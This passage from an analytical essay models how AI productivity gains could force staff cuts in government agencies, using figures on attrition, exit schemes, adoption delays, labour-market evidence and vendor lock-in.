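| 25% in one year | 8,160 | 1,840 | 600 | 1,240 to transfer or dismiss |
| 25% in total, spread evenly over five years | 8,833 | 1,167 | 2,856 | Agency hires about 1,690 |
| 25% every year for five years | 3,618 | 6,382 | 2,081 | About 4,300 to transfer or dismiss |

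Spreading the 25 per cent gain over five years removes the problem. Output per employee then rises by about 4.6 per cent a year, the workload grows by 10 per cent over the period, and the agency recruits every year. Spreading the gain over three years would be just enough, since attrition on these inputs can absorb a gain of up to 8.5 per cent a year. But this works only if the gain happens once. If AI keeps improving and the agency gains 25 per cent every year, departures fall short of the required staff reduction in the first year and never make up the difference.

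### Attrition now

*Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) reports that 6.9 per cent of staff left the British civil service in 2025–26, close to the illustrative 6 per cent. At that rate, an agency whose workload grows by 2 per cent a year could absorb an annual productivity gain of 9.6 per cent. The 37,945 leavers included 3,555 people who were dismissed and 2,690 who took paid voluntary exits. Resignations and retirements alone came to about 5.1 per cent of staff, enough to absorb a gain of 7.5 per cent.

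In the United States, the personnel office classed 129,000 of the 317,000 federal departures in 2025 as routine attrition, according to Bloomberg News' *Federal workforce's toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Routine attrition was therefore roughly 6 per cent of the workforce. The usual rate may be higher, because some people who would have left anyway probably took the government's offer of paid leave first.

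Attrition tends to fall when other jobs are scarce. Turnover in the British civil service was 5.9 per cent in 2020–21, the first year of the pandemic. If AI also reduces office hiring in private firms, fewer civil servants will have other jobs to move to. If British resignations halved, from 3.1 per cent of staff to about 1.5, the gain an agency could absorb would fall below 6 per cent a year. Britain's PCS union wants a promise of no compulsory redundancies, which would cost the government little if gains stayed below these thresholds but could cost a great deal if they exceeded them.

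Agencies can also pay people to leave. The National Audit Office expects more than 8,500 British civil servants to leave under exit schemes by March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each. At that price, the agency in the example could pay all 1,240 surplus people to leave for about £78 million. If each of the 1,840 abolished posts cost £50,000 a year, the agency would recover the money within a year. The American government relied on paid departures for a much larger cut. Its 22 largest agencies lost more than 11 per cent of their staff between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO. Over roughly the same period, there were 136,822 deferred resignations and 10,436 formal layoffs, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. Even that number of layoffs was unusually high, as the government had not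 laid off more than 300 people in any of the previous ten years.

People who accept such offers may not be the ones whose work is disappearing. GAO found that the number of employees aged 60 or over at the US personnel office fell by 49 per cent between December 2024 and March 2026. Of those who left, 57 per cent had at least 11 years of federal service, according to MeriTalk. An agency that loses experienced staff has fewer people who can spot an AI system's mistakes.

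Attrition can also be enough to cover the average cut across a workforce but not the deeper cuts in some parts of it. A Dutch plan to remove 15 per cent of civil service posts by 2035 needs a cut of less than 2 per cent a year, well within normal turnover. But The Straits Times reports that ministries, inspectorates and agencies that carry out policy could shrink by as much as 60 per cent. That would mean losing nearly 10 per cent of staff every year for nine years. At the British rate of attrition, even a complete hiring freeze would reduce their staff by only about 47 per cent over that period.

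### Installation took years

The US tax agency took most of the 1960s to convert its regions one at a time, which gave people time to leave or find another post. Governments still move slowly because they have to run procurements, connect AI to old systems and make sure that decisions will stand up to a legal challenge. Almost 10 per cent of English health trusts still had no electronic patient record in February 2025, and in September 2025 the OECD reported that government AI projects often remained pilots. France tested an AI assistant for ten months before offering it to all public sector workers. In the trial, the assistant reduced writing time by about 12 per cent, which would save only 4 per cent of the day for someone who writes for a third of it.

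Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, expects AI to spread slowly everywhere. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026) published in translation, he predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5 per cent of work over ten years. He compared AI with speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 per cent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from the technology for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible software.

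Most of these delays occur when agencies build systems, and much AI reaches staff without that step. The British Copilot trial added an assistant to programs that officials already used. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) reports on a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks. About 40 per cent of those whose employers had neither encouraged nor provided AI chatbots had used them at work anyway. An AI agent that can use the same screens as a clerk may also let an agency adopt AI without first replacing its old system.

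The first installation will probably still be slow in most agencies, but the delay helps only if the agency uses it to prepare. An agency that spends five years on approvals and then gains 25 per cent in one year faces the same surplus of staff as one that started immediately. It can avoid the surplus by filling posts temporarily while it waits, as the tax agency did in the 1960s, but only if managers know years ahead which posts will no longer be needed.

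### Workloads were growing

Growth in government programmes such as Medicare hid a good deal of the job displacement from earlier computerisation. Demand for government services could grow again, partly because of AI. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of people using AI to send governments more complaints, court claims and other requests, which they call "agentic flooding". Some eligible people never claim their benefits, and an AI system that helped them apply would also add to the caseload.

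Recent staffing figures fit this view. Dutch government staff numbers rose by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025, and Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, notes that governments there hired again after earlier cuts. The British civil service reached 524,000 full-time equivalent staff in March 2026, its highest level since 2005 (Markson, 2026, *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*).

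But with a one-year gain of 25 per cent, the agency in the example could avoid transfers and dismissals only if its workload grew by 17.5 per cent that year. AI can also answer many of the requests that it helps people write. If it does, the extra requests add to the agency's output without adding much work for its staff. And more demand does not produce more posts unless legislators pay for them. They may instead choose longer queues, or fees that discourage requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such fees could shut out people with genuine claims.

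### The new system needed many workers

When the US Treasury introduced its first computers, it created roughly two new posts for every three it removed. If AI created new posts at the same rate, the agency in the example would add about 1,230 posts while removing 1,840. The net loss of about 610 would almost match a year's attrition.

There is some evidence that AI creates work for people. Among the Danish chatbot users, about 8 per cent had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, and the share was 17 per cent where employers actively promoted chatbot use. These tasks included checking AI output, drafting, generating ideas, and fitting the tools into existing procedures. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

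These tasks were added to existing jobs, and employers did not need to hire anyone for them. Employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Keypunching, the largest source of new jobs in the 1950s, has no obvious equivalent, because an AI model can read the form itself. Agencies will need people to check its decisions, but another model can do some of the checking, so the number of new posts will depend partly on whether the law requires a person to make or approve each decision. Legislators can change such a rule much more easily than engineers in 1960 could have removed the need for punched cards.

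### Other clerical work stayed much the same

Transfers within an agency matter most when a productivity gain is concentrated in one unit. Suppose the whole 5 per cent gain in the first example comes from a processing division of 1,000 people. The other 9,000 staff are no more productive, so the agency needs 9,180 people in their units to handle the larger workload. This leaves 534 posts in the division, where 940 people remain after attrition. There are 720 openings elsewhere in the agency for the 406 surplus staff, 540 from attrition and 180 from growth.

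| | AI affects only the division | AI also raises output elsewhere by 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus staff in the division | 406 | 406 |
| Openings in the rest of the agency | 720 | 40 |
| Surplus staff with no opening | 0 | 366 |

A much smaller productivity gain in the other jobs is enough to remove nearly all the openings. Earlier machines left plenty of similar work alone, but a general model could help with the processing, the enquiry office the clerks would have moved to and the checking of its own output. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of 236 occupations, argues that AI agents can cover a whole procedure, so the occupation may not survive. Most forecasts, according to the study, assume that automation takes over tasks one at a time while people coordinate the rest. Its displacement estimates come from a model, not from counts of jobs already lost.

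The opposing argument is that many jobs are hard to split up. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, describes most jobs as bundles of tasks that one person has to perform together. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted ten years ago that they would be replaced. Hospitals now use AI to read scans, but radiologists also check patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports, and they are in short supply. A benefits officer who interviews claimants and decides disputed cases has a similar mix of work, unlike a clerk who keys forms all day.

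AI could also make transfers easier. The US tax agency found in the 1990s that clerks took much longer to train for unrelated work, and an AI assistant that explains the rules while they work might shorten that training. Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to have changed occupation, most often into IT support and clerical roles that require no formal credentials. But AI help also makes outsiders easier to train, and if a tool can teach a job quickly, it may soon do much of that job itself.

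### What has happened to exposed jobs

Economists usually analyse these changes with the framework in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), but it also raises productivity, which can increase demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks in which people have an advantage bring work back to them (the reinstatement effect). Automation always reduces workers' share of income and can reduce total demand for labour, while new tasks always raise both. The paper attributes slow US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

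The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no widespread displacement across the economy.

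The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and the number of people leaving changed little. An agency that followed the same pattern could report no dismissals even though it had closed its usual entry route for new clerks.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on jobs or pay. They linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots appeared. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent as of December 2024. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

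This seriously challenges the American findings, because it suggests that something other than AI lowered employment in those occupations. It does not settle the matter, because the Danish data end 18 months before the American data, and chatbots in 2024 could do much less than the agents now available. The American gap widened from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they acknowledge that it shrinks when they allow for education and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

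The American figures are a particularly uncertain guide to government. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026) reports that the gap is larger in its payroll sample than in national surveys, and that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

### The dispute over new tasks

Economists disagree most about whether people would still get the new tasks if AI became much more capable. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task framework with Acemoglu and now advises the AI company Anthropic, examined the extreme case in which computers can do all useful work. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, the amount of each kind of work done is:

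work done = human labour + computing ÷ α

Here α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. New tasks do not preserve employment in this model, because each has its own α and computers can do it too. People keep working because computing is scarce and has other uses. If the computing that would replace an hour of casework is worth £30 elsewhere, an employer will pay a caseworker up to £30 for that hour. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI, but that workers' share of national income would fall towards zero as computing grew. He expects people to keep some tasks that growth does not depend on, possibly including customer support and judicial work, which resemble jobs in government offices.

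Acemoglu, by contrast, doubts that AI will soon be able to do whole jobs reliably. He thinks human and artificial intelligence are good at different things, so developers should build tools that help workers, such as one that predicts which pupils will struggle and leaves the teaching to teachers. He sees companies' fixation on automation as a choice that governments could change by taxing labour and capital equally and subsidising demonstration projects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

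For a single agency, the speed of such a change matters almost as much as its size. Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 posts in the example are entry-level and AI removes half of them, with no other changes. The agency would lose 1,250 posts. Spread over five years, that is 250 a year, less than half of normal attrition. In a single year, it is twice what attrition can cover. A large agency could therefore absorb even the losses Amodei forecasts without dismissals if they took five years, though it would hire far fewer young people.

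Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025, 62.6 per cent of American adults were in the labour force. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 per cent if AI progressed slowly and 55 per cent if it progressed rapidly. The forecasts for rapid progress ranged from 45.5 per cent at the 10th percentile to 61 per cent at the 90th, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Participation would hardly fall at the top of that range, but at the bottom it would fall by more than a quarter, and few agencies would have anywhere to transfer their surplus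 staff.

### When the system belongs to a vendor

In 1984 a few hundred operators could stop Britain's pensions computer because they worked for the department and nobody else could run it. An AI model usually runs in a data centre belonging to its developer or a cloud company, whose engineers serve many customers and are not involved in disputes over civil service shifts. The model therefore keeps running if clerks strike, and a strike might even encourage the agency to use it to decide more cases without staff.

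Staff still have some leverage, mostly before the system works. The agency needs them to explain exceptions that aren't in the manual and to identify the model's early mistakes. After that, they have much less to withhold, so a union would do better to negotiate job security at the start. This is difficult in the United States because federal law reserves decisions about contracting out to management.

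A law requiring a person to approve decisions could put staff in a position similar to the operators'. If an AI system prepares 300 benefit decisions a day and ten officers have to sign them, those ten can stop all 300. Their power would last only as long as the rule, and a government facing a strike would have a strong reason to relax it.

Much of the bargaining power that operators lost could pass to the vendor. Suppose the agency in the example has cut 1,840 posts and saves £92 million a year. Once the clerks have left, going back to the old method would mean recruiting and training replacements, which could take years. A vendor that knew this could raise its price by a large part of the £92 million, and the agency would still be better off keeping the vendor. Staff cuts made through attrition carry this risk as much as dismissals do.

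Competition limits the vendor's power. Several companies sell capable models, and an agency that keeps its own records, instructions and test cases can switch between them far more easily than a 1980s department could replace a mainframe. Switching is much harder if one company also runs the case-handling software and holds the data. Governments already worry about this kind of dependence. The Dutch government says it will favour domestic and European suppliers, and Britain's £330 million health data contract with the American company Palantir has become contentious over value for money and data security.

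These worries may be unions' best remaining opportunity, because some terms that protect staff also protect the agency. A contract could give the agency the right to change supplier and inspect errors, and the agency could keep enough trained people to run essential payments if the system failed. A department that had already let its experienced clerks go would find it much harder to mount an emergency operation like the one in 1984.
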